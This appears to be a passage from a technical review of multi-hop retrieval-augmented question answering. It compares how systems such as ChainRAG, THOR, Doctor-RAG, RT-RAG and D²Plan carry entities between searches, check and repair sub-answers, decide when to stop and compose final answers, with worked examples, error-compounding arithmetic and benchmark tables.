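A question about the nursery rhyme that inspired the title *What Are Little Girls Made Of?* illustrates both problems. The task is to find the rhyme's number in the Roud Folk Song Index, a catalog of traditional songs. All three systems compared correctly identify the rhyme as "What Are Little Boys Made Of?" In plain decomposition, the next question refers to "this nursery rhyme", and the system gets the number wrong. ChainRAG puts the title into its query, but the search returns four sentences that all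 begin "It has a Roud Folk Song Index number of", each with a different number. The sentences don't identify the rhyme, and the model picks the wrong number.

DER-RAG puts the subject of the source passage in front of each sentence before the model reads it, which lets the model pick the right number. A language model identifies each passage's subject in advance, using one call per passage, which cost $1.15 for 5,927 passages. The search index does not change.

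To measure the effect separately from retrieval, Lee and Lim gave the model the gold passages and distractors in three forms. Splitting the passages into sentences lowered F1 by 2.2 to 2.9 points, and adding the subjects raised it by 1.6 to 3.2. The paper's introduction reports larger gains, of 5.2 to 9.2 points in exact match, from a test on retrieved sentences. In the test with supplied passages, adding the subjects lowered exact match on MuSiQue by half a point.

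In that test, whole passages did about as well as sentences with subjects, so a system that already gives its model whole passages would gain little from the prefix. The benefit comes from combining precise search with readable evidence. With an ordinary search on MuSiQue, F1 was 34.9 for whole passages, 44.7 for bare sentences and 47.7 for sentences with subjects.

HyperProve also carries evidence from one search to the next. It breaks the collection into short factual statements and links those that share an entity or a source document. After answering a sub-question, it starts the next search from up to ten statements connected to the answer and its evidence, plus ten new ones found with the rewritten sub-question. The new statements let it recover if the previous answer led to the wrong part of the collection. If it can't answer a sub-question, it carries forward the highest-ranked statements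 instead. HyperProve got 71.6% of MuSiQue questions right, compared with ChainRAG's 60.0%, but the systems differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the carried evidence.

### How a wrong answer spreads

All these methods insert the model's answer into the next query, whether or not it is right. *THOR* (Ling, Xu and Sun, 2026) illustrates the danger with the question "Which university did the author of *The Hobbit* attend?" The first search returns a page about Peter Jackson, who directed the films, and the model takes him to be the author instead of J. R. R. Tolkien. The next search is therefore for the university Jackson attended, and the model answers from pages about his education. This second step is sound by itself, but it is about the wrong person.

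A better query makes this kind of error harder to notice. If the model has wrongly identified the author as Peter Jackson, the query "Which university did Peter Jackson attend?" returns pages that look relevant but are about the wrong man. The vaguer query "Which university did this author attend?" would probably return a jumble of results, which might at least prompt the model to look again.

A system can also fix on the wrong person before it has answered the first hop. In an example from *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the question is who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, who married Helen Pitts Douglass. The system searches for "The North Star, publisher, married", settles on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and uses its remaining searches on Nell's marriage, even though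 the collection contains both facts it needs. Wei and colleagues call this *search drift*.

Repeating a search doesn't help if the name in it is wrong. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a system that searched for the television network NBC when it needed CBS, ran the same search four times, and then made up an answer. *Reasoning in Trees* (2026) lists bad decomposition and errors that spread from one step to the next as the two main ways multi-hop systems fail, and describes methods that work one step at a time as especially prone to spreading errors.

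### The arithmetic of four hops

At 90% accuracy per hop, with independent errors, a system gets a whole four-hop chain right about 66% of the time. Now suppose a checker catches half of the errors and the system corrects every one it catches. The error rate per hop falls from 10% to 5%, and the chance of a fully correct chain becomes:

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

The share of chains with an error falls from 34% to 19%. In general, if the error rate is *e*, the system catches and corrects a share *c* of errors, and the chain has *k* hops, the chance is:

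$$\big(1 - (1-c)\,e\big)^k$$

This assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer.

In practice, the errors are not independent. Some questions are harder than others at every hop, which concentrates the errors in fewer chains. If half of all questions have a 100% success rate at each hop and the other half have 80%, the average is still 90%. But about 70% of four-hop chains then have no errors, compared with 66% if errors were independent.

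A checker may also make the same mistakes as the model. If the same model answers a sub-question and checks the answer, it may approve Jackson as the author of *The Hobbit* for the same reason it gave that answer. The checker could then catch half the errors in easy chains and almost none in hard ones, so the 81% would be too high for the questions that most need checking.

Earlier errors can also cause later ones. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple model of this, in which the error rate at step *t* is:

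$$q_t \approx \bar{q}\,(1+c_{\text{ctx}})^{t-1}$$

Here *q̄* is the error rate when all the earlier steps are correct, and *c*<sub>ctx</sub> is how strongly earlier errors raise that rate. The paper does not estimate either number from data. For example, values of 10% and 0.5 give error rates of 10%, 15%, 22.5% and about 34% over four steps. The chance of a fully correct chain is still 66%, because the extra errors occur only in chains that have already gone wrong. But the fourth step appears more than three times as error-prone as the first, even though it is no harder when the earlier answers are right.

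Finally, a chain with a wrong sub-answer can still end in the right final answer, as in the search for the Yale newspaper, where the assumed city was wrong. So the 66% is an estimate of how often the whole chain is right, and the final answer may be right somewhat more often.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a related objection to predictions that long model outputs must fail because every token carries the same risk of error. It argues that a small number of key tokens carry most of the risk. The paper does not discuss hops, but the name of a bridge entity is a natural example of a key token, since every later search depends on it.

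### How often the evidence is there

Mo and colleagues measured how much less often the needed evidence is retrieved at later hops. They ran their version of Self-Ask on MuSiQue and, for each of the dataset's reference sub-questions, had a language model judge whether the passages retrieved up to that hop contained the answer. The last column of the table, added here for comparison, shows the rates that would result if the first hop's rate of 68.5% applied at every hop and each hop depended on all the earlier ones.

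| Hop | Sub-questions | Evidence present | 68.5% compounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,417 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 2,417 | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 1,165 | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| 4 | 405 | 18.5% | 22.0% |

The measured decline is close to what compounding alone would produce. The match is partly coincidence, since only the longer questions have third and fourth hops, and those questions may be harder from the start. Still, later hops don't need to be much harder to produce a decline this steep, because a system that misses one bridge entity can't follow the rest of the chain.

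Mo and colleagues report that the gold passage was missing at 30.7% of hops. At another 27.3%, the system had retrieved the passage, but the judge did not find the needed fact in it. They call this second kind of failure the *fact-grounding gap*. It accounts for 47% of the two groups combined, and they conclude that even a perfect retriever would leave nearly half of the failures unresolved.

The paper also gives a stricter count, which requires the system to have retrieved the gold passage at the hop in question. By that count, the fact was missing at 598 of 6,401 hops, or about 9%. Those 598 hops are about 18% of the hops that the judge marked as unanswerable, compared with 47% under the first count.

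The looser count adds 1,164 hops where the system supposedly had the gold passage, but the judge found the fact at only 13 of them, about 1%. When the system retrieved the gold passage at the hop itself, the judge found the fact 82% of the time. The contents of the passages are unlikely to explain such a large difference. It may arise because the looser count includes gold passages that the system retrieved only at a later hop, after the point where the judge assessed the evidence.

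Even the 9% may be slightly high. Mo and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators on 200 hops. The two disagreed on 16, and the judge was stricter in 12 of those. Ambiguous sub-questions, such as the one about the performer of *Green*, may also have led the judge to reject good evidence.

The problem does seem real, though. When Mo and colleagues repeated the test with a dense retriever, the stricter count rose from 598 to 725. Where both retrievers found the gold passage, 77% of the hops that failed with BM25 also failed with the dense retriever, so changing the search method helps little with these hops.

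Better retrieval still helped. Mo and colleagues retrieved 20 passages with BM25 at each hop, then kept the best three using a *cross-encoder*, a model that reads a query and a passage together and scores how well they match. This *reranking* raised accuracy from 51.8% to 60.9%. Accuracy was almost as high, at 60.3%, when they reranked only the half of hops that a small trained model had flagged as lacking evidence.

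Accuracy rose by 25.3 points on questions with missing gold passages. It barely changed on questions where the system had the passage but not the fact. The distinction between the two kinds of failure is therefore useful, but the 47% greatly overstates how much of the problem better search can't fix. On the stricter count, most failed hops are failures to find the passage, and putting the right name in the query can help with those.

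### Checking an answer before using it

A system can stop an error from spreading by checking each sub-answer before it writes the next query. THOR, the system that Ling and colleagues built, makes three checks:

1. **Does the evidence mention the entity that the sub-question is about?** A program looks for a matching string.
2. **Is the answer the right type of thing?** If the sub-question asks for a person, for example, the answer has to be a person. A language model decides.
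3. **Does the evidence support the answer to this sub-question?** A language model decides this too.

If all three checks pass, THOR saves the answer and moves on. It searches again with a refined query if the evidence doesn't mention the entity, and rewrites the sub-question if either of the other checks fails. After repeated failures at the same hop, it revises the whole plan.

In the *Hobbit* example, the page about Peter Jackson passes the first check because it mentions *The Hobbit*, and Jackson passes the second because he is a person. Only the third check can catch the error, by detecting that the page describes him as a director, not the author. If it misses the error, all three checks will probably pass at the next hop, because the pages about Jackson's education support an answer about Jackson. Checking is therefore most valuable at the hop where the name first appears.

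With GPT-3.5, removing the checker lowered THOR's exact match from 48.5 to 34.4 on MuSiQue, from 69.3 to 54.9 on HotpotQA and from 75.6 to 72.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The checks also trigger new searches and rewritten sub-questions, so these drops don't measure the effect of checking alone. A system that simply made more attempts might recover part of the difference. Ling and colleagues also report that THOR still accepts wrong answers when the evidence differs in only a small detail from what the question needs.

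Wei and colleagues use a checklist to address search drift. Their system, ExecutionRAG, lists the sub-questions after a first search and marks each one as waiting, being searched for, answered or dropped. Each new query has to target an open sub-question. The checklist keeps the model from losing track of sub-questions, and the system records every passage that supported an answer.

On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, a baseline search agent gave 382 wrong answers while missing a gold passage, compared with 234 for ExecutionRAG using the same retriever. Total wrong answers barely changed, from 551 to 533. The share of errors that Wei and colleagues attribute to reasoning rose from 9% to 26%, partly because the model marked items as answered too early.

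Labeling explains some of that shift. When ExecutionRAG closed an item without the necessary evidence, Wei and colleagues counted the failure as a reasoning error. The baseline has no checklist, so they would have counted a similar failure there as missing evidence. The fall from 382 to 234 therefore overstates how much more evidence the system found with the checklist. The small change in total errors is easier to interpret, and it suggests that tracking open sub-questions helps little if the model can't reliably tell when it has answered them.

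### Keeping more than one candidate

A system that is unsure of a bridge entity can carry several candidates forward. In the *Hobbit* example, it would search for both Tolkien's university and Jackson's. If the first choice is right 90% of the time and the correct name is among the top two 95% of the time, the correct chain is still among the candidates after four hops about 81% of the time. This matches the figure for the checker that catches half of the errors, but here the system still has to pick the right chain at the end.

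That choice can be difficult because a search for universities can find evidence about both men, which gives the system no reason to prefer Tolkien. The system then has to compare how well the first hop's evidence supports each man as the author. Extra candidates help more when a later hop rules one out, for example when the question asks for a novelist's military rank and only one candidate served.

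Keeping several candidate answers also requires more searches. With two candidates at each hop and no pruning, a four-hop chain needs up to 15 searches, because the number of branches doubles at each hop. *Beam search* limits this by keeping only the best few chains after each hop. If it keeps two, the chain needs seven searches.

PropRAG, one of the systems in Nguyen Phu and colleagues' comparison, uses beam search to follow several paths through a collection of linked statements. It scores every path against the original question, even after it has found a bridge entity. On one four-hop question, it failed to connect the Last Supper to Peter and followed a path about Venice instead. PropRAG was the most accurate of the ten older systems on HotpotQA, at 85.8%, but second to last on MuSiQue, at 50.9%. It differs from the others in many ways, but the pattern fits the idea that following several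 paths helps little on long chains if the scoring doesn't use the latest answer.

### Restarting from the failed hop

If an error gets through, the system can start over, but that throws away any hops it got right. *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest step that went wrong, keeps everything before it and redoes the rest.

Doctor-RAG first has a language model judge whether the retrieved documents are enough to answer the question. It then identifies the type of error and the first faulty step, and chooses a repair:

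- If the answer is right but in the wrong form, it rewrites only the answer.
- If the evidence is sufficient but the reasoning is wrong, it reasons again from the last good step, using the documents it already has.
- If the queries were sensible but the retriever missed the evidence, it rewrites them and asks for more results.
- If faulty reasoning led to the wrong queries, it makes a new plan from that point and searches again.

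The *Hobbit* error belongs to the last group. The first step was wrong, so there would be nothing to keep. If the system had correctly identified Tolkien and then searched for the wrong fact about him, Doctor-RAG could keep his name and redo only the second hop.

Jiao and colleagues compared it with three other repairs. One runs the whole process again, and another checks the steps in order and restarts after the last step that passes. The third, RAG-Critic, diagnoses the run as a whole and plans a new one. The table shows how many points each repair added to the exact-match score of a ReAct system using Qwen3-8B, and the average number of tokens per repair.

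| Repair | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything again | 17.4 | 11.6 | 6.0 | 8,113 |
| Check each step in order | 12.4 | 9.4 | 3.6 | 9,927 |
| RAG-Critic | 18.0 | 13.4 | 8.6 | 15,610 |
| Doctor-RAG | 25.8 | 19.6 | 10.0 | 5,261 |

Doctor-RAG repaired the most answers and used the fewest tokens, partly because it finds the faulty step. In a separate test on HotpotQA, removing this ability raised token use from 4,483 to 6,012 and reduced the gain in exact match from 17.3 points to 14.3.

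Jiao and colleagues applied all four methods only to answers already known to be wrong, so a repair could never spoil a correct answer. A deployed system would first have to decide which answers to repair, and every correct answer it changed by mistake would reduce the gain. The scores also include answers that were right in substance and needed only a change of form, a problem unrelated to failed hops.

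Errors that spread from one search to the next are among the hardest to repair. When faulty reasoning had led ReAct to the wrong queries, Doctor-RAG fixed 27% of the failures on HotpotQA and 9% on MuSiQue. Better diagnosis should help, since Doctor-RAG's diagnosis matched human labels only about 61% of the time. But even when Jiao and colleagues supplied the correct error type and step, Doctor-RAG repaired only 13% of all ReAct's failures on MuSiQue. After a correct diagnosis, the system still has to find the missing passage and get every later hop right.

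## Planning ahead, replanning and deciding when to stop

Doctor-RAG repairs a chain of searches after it has led to a wrong answer. A system can also change its approach while it is still searching, and how easily it can do so depends on how much it planned in advance.

### Three arrangements for one question

A system could answer "Are the directors of *Jaws* and *Casino Royale* from the same country?" in three ways. In *plan-first decomposition*, a model writes sub-questions about both directors and both countries before any search. In a step-by-step method such as ReAct or Self-Ask, it chooses each search after reading the previous result. It can also start with a full plan and revise it whenever a search fails.

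Suppose the search for the director of *Casino Royale* returns only a passage about Ian Fleming's novel, which has no director. In the table, the step-by-step system sends one query at a time.

| Arrangement | Rounds if every search works | What happens when the novel turns up | Rounds needed then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first | 2 | The last sub-question has no name to use, so the system guesses or gives up | 2, with no reliable answer |
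| Step by step | 4 | The model notices the mistake and searches for the film | 5 |
| Plan and revise | 2 | The model rewrites the failed sub-question to ask about the film and keeps the rest | 3 |

Plan-first decomposition suits questions like this one, where the structure is clear from the wording and several searches can run at once. A person or a program can also inspect the whole plan before any searches run. Step-by-step search is better when the results determine what to ask next. Revising a plan offers both advantages, but the model has to judge every result and sometimes rewrite the remaining sub-questions, which takes extra calls.

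A plan that can't change is risky. In the DetouR comparison, the planner that generated its queries in advance did much worse than IRCoT on HotpotQA. Planning less can reduce this risk. The system in *Only Ask What You Don't Know* (2026) plans only for the information that is still missing, whereas the older PAR-RAG generates all its sub-questions at the start from the model's internal knowledge.

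Ji and colleagues treat the arrangement as one of four choices that define a multi-hop system:

- **When to search.** A system can search once and then read, alternate searching with reasoning, plan first, or explore many possible chains and pick the best.
- **How to organize the text.** The collection can be a flat list of passages, a hierarchy of summaries, a graph of linked facts, or a set of very long documents.
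- **How to choose the next step.** The system can follow fixed rules, use a trained model, or compare several possible continuations. A separate checker can also trigger another search.
- **When to stop.** The system can use a fixed budget, a measure of confidence, or a checker, which may itself be a trained model.

IRCoT alternates between searching and reasoning over a flat list of passages, using fixed rules and a fixed budget. PAR-RAG plans first but also uses a checker, and Ji and colleagues cite gains of roughly 15 to 30 points in exact match over the best methods without planning. These gains seem to conflict with the planner's poor result in the DetouR comparison, but they come from PAR-RAG's own paper, and Ji and colleagues warn that scores from papers with different models, retrievers and budgets are only suggestive. The checker may also explain part of the difference, because it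 lets the system react to a bad result.

### A tree of sub-questions

RT-RAG, the system in *Reasoning in Trees*, plans first but can repair part of its plan. It works as follows:

1. The model identifies what the question asks for, which entities it names, and which entities the system still has to find.
2. It splits the question in two and keeps splitting the parts until each needs only one search. This produces a tree with the original question at the top. The two parts of a split can be independent, or one can need the other's answer.
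3. The model writes five candidate trees, and the system keeps one with the most common shape, judged by depth and number of sub-questions.
4. Starting at the bottom of the tree, the system searches for each sub-question, has the model write five answers, and keeps the most frequent. If the evidence is insufficient, the model has to answer "None", and the system tries a reworded query.
5. The model combines each pair of answers to answer the question above them, until it reaches the top.

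If a sub-question has no answer, or its answer doesn't help, the system can abandon that split and search directly for an answer to the parent question. One test question asks for the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the eastern coast of the continent where Ulises Solís was born. RT-RAG planned to find Solís's birthplace and then its continent, but the collection did not contain his birthplace. It dropped both sub-questions and searched for "In which continent was Ulises Solís born?" Such a search can succeed because a passage can indicate the continent without naming a town, for instance by giving a nationality. RT-RAG found North America, then John Cabot, and finally his son Sebastian.

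Planning first also helps to preserve the wording of the question. One example question was about the home city of the author of a novel about a roe deer. Self-Ask correctly identified the author as Felix Salten, but then generated sub-questions about the novel's title and Salten's birthplace, and answered "Pest, Austria-Hungary". RT-RAG wrote a sub-question about the author's home city before it started searching, and it found the correct answer, Vienna.

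The table gives F1 with GPT-4o-mini on 200 questions from each dataset.

| Method | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Ask | 47.7 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| IRCoT | 43.1 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| ChainRAG, using sub-answers | 50.5 | 62.6 | 60.7 |
| RT-RAG | 54.4 | 75.1 | 65.3 |

RT-RAG was tested on so few questions that only its lead on 2WikiMultihopQA, where questions are easy to split, is large enough to be convincing. On HotpotQA, the version of ChainRAG that answers from retrieved sentences came within a point of RT-RAG.

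Most of the benefit seems to come from splitting the question, not from voting on the split. With a 14-billion-parameter model, allowing a second level in the tree raised F1 from 38.7 to 47.6 on MuSiQue and from 58.0 to 73.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA. A third and fourth level together added at most 2.4 points on any dataset. Choosing a tree without the vote lowered F1 by only 0.8 to 3.1 points. The vote compares the trees' shapes, so it can reject a tree with too many sub-questions, but it can't distinguish a good split from a bad one of the same size.

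The votes also require a lot of computation. For the Lost Gravity question, the model would write five trees and at least ten answers, whereas Self-Ask needs only three calls.

### Revising the plan after failed searches

*D²PLAN* (Luo, Wu and Feng, 2026) makes revision a regular part of the search and divides the work between two models. The *Reasoner* writes the plan and the search queries. The *Purifier* reads the retrieved passages, checks whether they answer the current sub-question, and passes on only the relevant information. If the passages don't answer it, the Purifier sends a short summary of what the search found.

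The Reasoner starts with an ordered list of sub-questions. When it solves one, it fills in the missing names in the next, much as ChainRAG does. When a search fails, it tries another query for the same sub-question, up to a fixed number of attempts. If every attempt fails, it rewrites that sub-question and all the remaining ones. In the *Casino Royale* example, the Purifier would report that the passage describes a novel, and the Reasoner would search again for the film.

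Luo and colleagues trained the Reasoner partly by reinforcement learning and compared it with other search agents trained that way. With a 7-billion-parameter Reasoner and a language model grading the answers, D²Plan answered 33.5% of MuSiQue questions and 56.3% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions correctly. R1-Searcher, the strongest of the other agents on average, scored 29.8% and 52.0%. On FRAMES, which includes questions with five or more hops, D²Plan scored 31.3% and R1-Searcher 25.6%.

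A test with a 3-billion-parameter Reasoner helps separate the value of having a plan from the value of changing it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Version | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 50.0 | 28.1 | 21.8 |
| Plan that stays fixed | 50.4 | 29.4 | 23.3 |
| Plan that can change | 52.5 | 33.1 | 26.0 |

The fixed plan added 0.4 to 1.5 points, and letting the plan change added another 2.2 to 3.8. These changes included both filling in names and rewriting the plan after failures. Missing names alone can ruin a search, so some of the gain probably came from filling them in rather than from replanning.

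Changing the plan also takes more searches. On MuSiQue, before reinforcement learning, the system averaged 2.65 searches per question with a fixed plan and 4.45 when it could change the plan. The sub-answers that turned up in the results rose from 1.22 to 1.44 per question, so the system made 68% more searches to find 18% more sub-answers. Almost two searches per question found none of the sub-answers.

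The Purifier offsets some of this overhead. On FRAMES, it cut the Reasoner's average context from 5,180 tokens to 1,883 and raised accuracy from 27.2% to 29.5%. On questions with five or more hops, accuracy rose from 13.0% to 20.7%. Total running time fell by 12%, even with the second model running, because the Reasoner had less text to process.

### Can step-by-step search beat perfect evidence?

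Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) report in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* that step-by-step search can produce better results than giving a model the gold passages directly. Researchers often treat the gold passages as an upper limit because no search could return better evidence. They tested eleven models on 1,186 chemistry questions with one to four hops, based on research papers, a database of compounds and Wikipedia. Astaraki and colleagues chose this dataset partly because models were less likely to know the answers already.

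Each model answered the questions under three conditions:

- **No passages.** The model answered from memory.
- **All gold passages at once.** The model received the paragraph behind each hop, with no distractors. Even for a four-hop question, this was only about 750 tokens of text.
- **Step-by-step retrieval.** The model could make up to five searches, each returning ten passages. Before each new query, it wrote a partial answer summarizing what it had found. It also kept up to two of the best passages from each earlier search.

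Average accuracy was 37.2% without passages, 69.1% with the gold passages and 80.9% with step-by-step retrieval. Every model did better with step-by-step retrieval than with the gold passages, by between 2.7 points (Mistral Large) and 25.6 points (GPT-4o). Astaraki and colleagues conclude that matching retrieval to the model's reasoning often matters more than having ideal evidence.

A follow-up test by Astaraki and colleagues weakens that conclusion. GPT-4o wrote an average of 10 tokens when given the gold passages, little more than the answer, but 449 with step-by-step retrieval, because it had to produce queries and partial answers. They therefore gave three models the gold passages again and told them to reason step by step before answering. The table shows accuracy as a percentage, with average output tokens in parentheses.

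| Model | Gold passages | Gold passages with written reasoning | Step-by-step retrieval | Share of the gain recovered by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 (10) | 78.1 (262) | 82.0 (449) | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1 (30) | 81.5 (910) | 84.5 (715) | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking mode | 73.3 (715) | 83.2 (2,134) | 86.1 (4,309) | 78% |

For GPT-4o, the instruction accounted for 21.8 of the 25.6 points gained, so most of the gain comes from written reasoning rather than from searching in steps. The pattern is similar for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The instruction added 10 points even in thinking mode, where the model already reasoned before answering. The original prompt for the gold passages may therefore have made them look less useful than they were.

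The remaining gap of about three to four points is probably real, since it appears for all three models. Astaraki and colleagues note that longer output can't fully explain it, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking mode wrote less during step-by-step retrieval and still scored higher. Handling one hop at a time may help, but the searches could also return useful passages outside the gold set, such as one giving another name for a compound, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieving in steps.

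These results suggest that a system with good passages should reason in writing before it runs more searches. Across all eleven models, step-by-step retrieval used about 3,300 output tokens per question, compared with about 500 for the gold passages without the extra instruction. The results are not evidence against step-by-step search in practice, where nobody supplies the gold passages.

Iteration also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. Mistral Large solved 13.8% of the questions only with step-by-step retrieval, but it got about 11% wrong that it had answered correctly with the gold passages, so its net gain was small.

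When models searched, they gave wrong answers to an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. The figure was 14.1% for Mistral Large and 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of these answers might change if a model simply answered the same question twice, but the fivefold difference suggests that some models are much more easily misled by what they retrieve. Many of the wrong answers occurred even though the retrieved text contained the correct one.

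### Rules for stopping

The simplest stopping rule is a **fixed budget** for searches, tokens or time. Nine of the eleven representative systems that Ji and colleagues classify use one, at least in part. The system in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes at most three searches and stops sooner if one returns no new documents. This avoids further searches when the system keeps finding the same documents, but searches can keep returning new documents long after the system has what it needs.

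Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, measured how much each extra search improved accuracy. A model answered 200 HotpotQA questions from whatever Search-R1 had retrieved so far. Exact match was 18.5% with no search, 34.0% after one, 43.0% after two, 46.0% after three and 47.0% after four. *PAR²-RAG* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several methods. Answers generally improved from three steps to five or seven, then leveled off or got worse at ten on some datasets. A budget that works well on one dataset can therefore be wrong for another with longer chains.

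**Confidence** rules stop retrieval when the model's confidence in its answer appears high. Systems can measure confidence by the probability of each token, as FLARE does, or by the agreement among several sampled answers. Many systems let the model end the process itself, as ReAct does with its finish command. These rules adapt to each question with little extra computation, but they fail when the model has high confidence in a wrong answer.

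**Evidence checks** base the decision to stop on the retrieved passages instead of the model's confidence. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) lists the claims the evidence must establish, one for each hop, and stops only when the evidence supports all of them. For Lost Gravity, the article on the ride would support the claim about the manufacturer but not the one about its country, so the search would continue. On three multi-hop datasets, HALT reduced unnecessary searches while largely preserving exact match. The reduction was smaller when a model wrote the claims from the question than when they came from the dataset's annotations, so the check depends on a good decomposition.

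When a search should stop also depends on how the answer will be used. In the chemistry study, GPT-5 could answer 390 of the multi-hop questions from memory. On 124 of them, it stopped after the one mandatory search even though the results didn't cover every hop. Many of those stops were reasonable if only the answer matters, but all of them were too early if users need a source for every step.

**Learned rules** use examples of past searches to predict whether to continue. Some earlier methods train a model to judge whether the current answer is good enough. *Stop-RAG* argues against this test because a poor answer doesn't mean that another search will help. The system may already have all the evidence but answer poorly because of distractors, in which case more passages could make the answer worse.

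Stop-RAG instead compares stopping now with stopping later. To collect training data, it runs each question to the maximum number of searches, *T*. After each search, the model answers the question eight times, and the average F1 becomes the score for stopping at that point. If *r<sub>t</sub>* is the score after *t* searches, the simplest training targets are:

$$Q(t, \text{stop}) = r_t, \qquad Q(t, \text{continue}) = \max(r_{t+1}, \dots, r_T)$$

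A trained network then estimates both values from the question and the search record, and the system stops when stopping has the higher value.

For example, suppose the average F1 for a question is 0.2 after one search, 0.9 after two and 0.8 after three. After the first search, stopping is worth 0.2 and continuing 0.9, so the system should continue. After the second, stopping is worth 0.9 and continuing 0.8, so it should stop. For a harder question with scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, a system that stopped only when the score reached 0.5 would use every search, even though Stop-RAG's targets show that more searching brings no improvement.

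These targets somewhat overestimate the value of continuing, because they use the best later score, and a real system might not recognize that point. They can also vary a lot depending on how later searches happen to turn out. As training goes on, Stop-RAG gives more weight to the network's own estimates of the value of the next few searches, which makes the targets steadier. The paper reports better answers than with a fixed number of rounds or a prompt asking a model whether to stop. The rule doesn't need token probabilities, so it also works with models available only through a company's interface.

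In *Beyond Monolithic Architectures*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) assign the decision to stop to a separate search role. One role first drafts a chain of sub-questions and answers from memory. The search role reads the chain and either writes a new query or ends the search, while other roles filter the results, correct the chain and write the answer. During training, the search role's reward is the change in F1 after each search and zero for stopping, so stopping becomes the best choice once further searches are unlikely to improve the answer. F1 was 58.3 on HotpotQA and 26.2 on MuSiQue, compared with 46.9 and 18.0 for Search-R1, but the systems differ in many ways besides how they stop.

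### What a badly timed stop costs

In the chemistry study, accuracy was much lower when models stopped too early than when they stopped too late. Astaraki and colleagues looked at questions that each model could not answer from memory. They counted a stop as too early if the model had made fewer searches than the question had hops and lacked sufficient evidence, and as too late if an earlier step had already provided enough. Average accuracy was 61.5% for early stops, 73.2% for late ones and 74.2% for well-timed ones. Part of the gap of almost 13 points between early and well-timed stops reflects differences in the questions, because those with hard-to-find evidence are more likely to end in an early stop.

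The choice of which questions to stop early on also matters. On questions that models had answered incorrectly when given the gold passages, GPT-5 often stopped after one search regardless of the number of hops, and was right about 64% of the time when it did. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped early, it was mostly on questions with fewer hops, and it was right about 79% of the time.

Stopping late mainly wastes searches and tokens. Luo found that Search-R1 made 143 of its 523 searches, or 27%, when the model could already give the correct answer. Stopping at the right time would have avoided 131 searches without losing any of Search-R1's correct answers. Without its Purifier, D²Plan added about 1,060 tokens of context per search on FRAMES. At that rate, 131 unnecessary searches over 200 questions would add about 700 tokens per question. Search-R1's true figure is probably lower, because it retrieved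 three passages per search, compared with five for D²Plan.

Some of those 143 searches were unnecessary only in hindsight. The model could answer 18.5% of the questions before searching, so up to 37 of the searches may have been first searches to check an answer it already had. On 10 of the 200 questions, though, the model had the correct answer at some point, kept searching and ended with a wrong one. Stopping at the right moment would have raised exact match from 46.5% to 51.5%.

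A real stopping rule has to find that moment without knowing the answer. Luo trained a 2-billion-parameter model to judge whether the evidence was sufficient and to list what was missing. On 800 other questions, it reduced the number of searches by only 3.7%, from 2,081 to 2,004, and exact match fell from 44.9% to 44.3%. It stopped early on 69 questions, in 27 cases before the model could give the correct answer. Most of those would have ended in a wrong answer anyway, so stopping early turned only six correct answers wrong and one wrong answer correct.

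Errors in a stopping rule add up because the first decision to stop is final. If a judge wrongly stops 10% of the time whenever evidence is missing, and a question needs four searches, the chance of stopping too early is:

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

A judge can look accurate when tested on individual steps and still make the whole system worse. In an earlier test, Luo trained a judge to answer only yes or no. It became better at ranking the points where stopping was safe, but when the system acted on the judge's decisions, the average number of searches fell from 2.6 to 1.4 and exact match fell from 36.5% to 31.5%. Training the judge to also list the missing information brought exact match back up to 35.5%, with an average of 2.4 searches.

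## Combining the sub-answers into a final answer

When the searches end, a system has sub-answers and passages but may not have a final answer yet. For "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?", it has the directors' names and birth years (Damien Chazelle, 1985, and Christopher Nolan, 1970), but the user wants the title of a film.

### Four ways to finish

The simplest method is to return the last sub-answer as the final answer. This suits a chain, where the last sub-question asks for the same thing as the original question. For example, the answer to "What country is Mack Rides from?" also answers the question about Lost Gravity. A comparison needs one more sub-question, such as "Which is earlier, #3 or #4?" With this method, any mistake in the last sub-answer carries over to the final answer.

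A system can instead give the model the original question and the list of sub-questions with their answers, but no passages. The input is short, and the model can still compare 1985 with 1970 and name the film, but it can't use any detail that the sub-questions left out.

IRCoT's reader and the last step of Decomposed Prompting answer the original question again from all the retrieved passages. This limits the harm from a wrong sub-answer, but the model has to work out the chain of reasoning again from a longer text, some of which is irrelevant.

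Some systems, such as ReAct, give the model both its earlier reasoning and the retrieved passages when it writes the final answer. The model can then check its earlier conclusions against the evidence, but it may also repeat an early mistake that a model given only the passages would have avoided.

### Sub-answers or retrieved text

Zhu and colleagues compared two ways for ChainRAG to generate its final answer. In the first, the model receives only the sub-questions and their answers. In the second, it receives only the retrieved sentences, after the system removes duplicates and reranks the rest. The table shows F1 on 200 questions from each dataset.

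| Model | Answers from | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Sub-answers | 50.5 | 62.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Retrieved text | 47.9 | 56.5 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sub-answers | 47.8 | 64.2 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Retrieved text | 49.4 | 65.9 | 64.5 |
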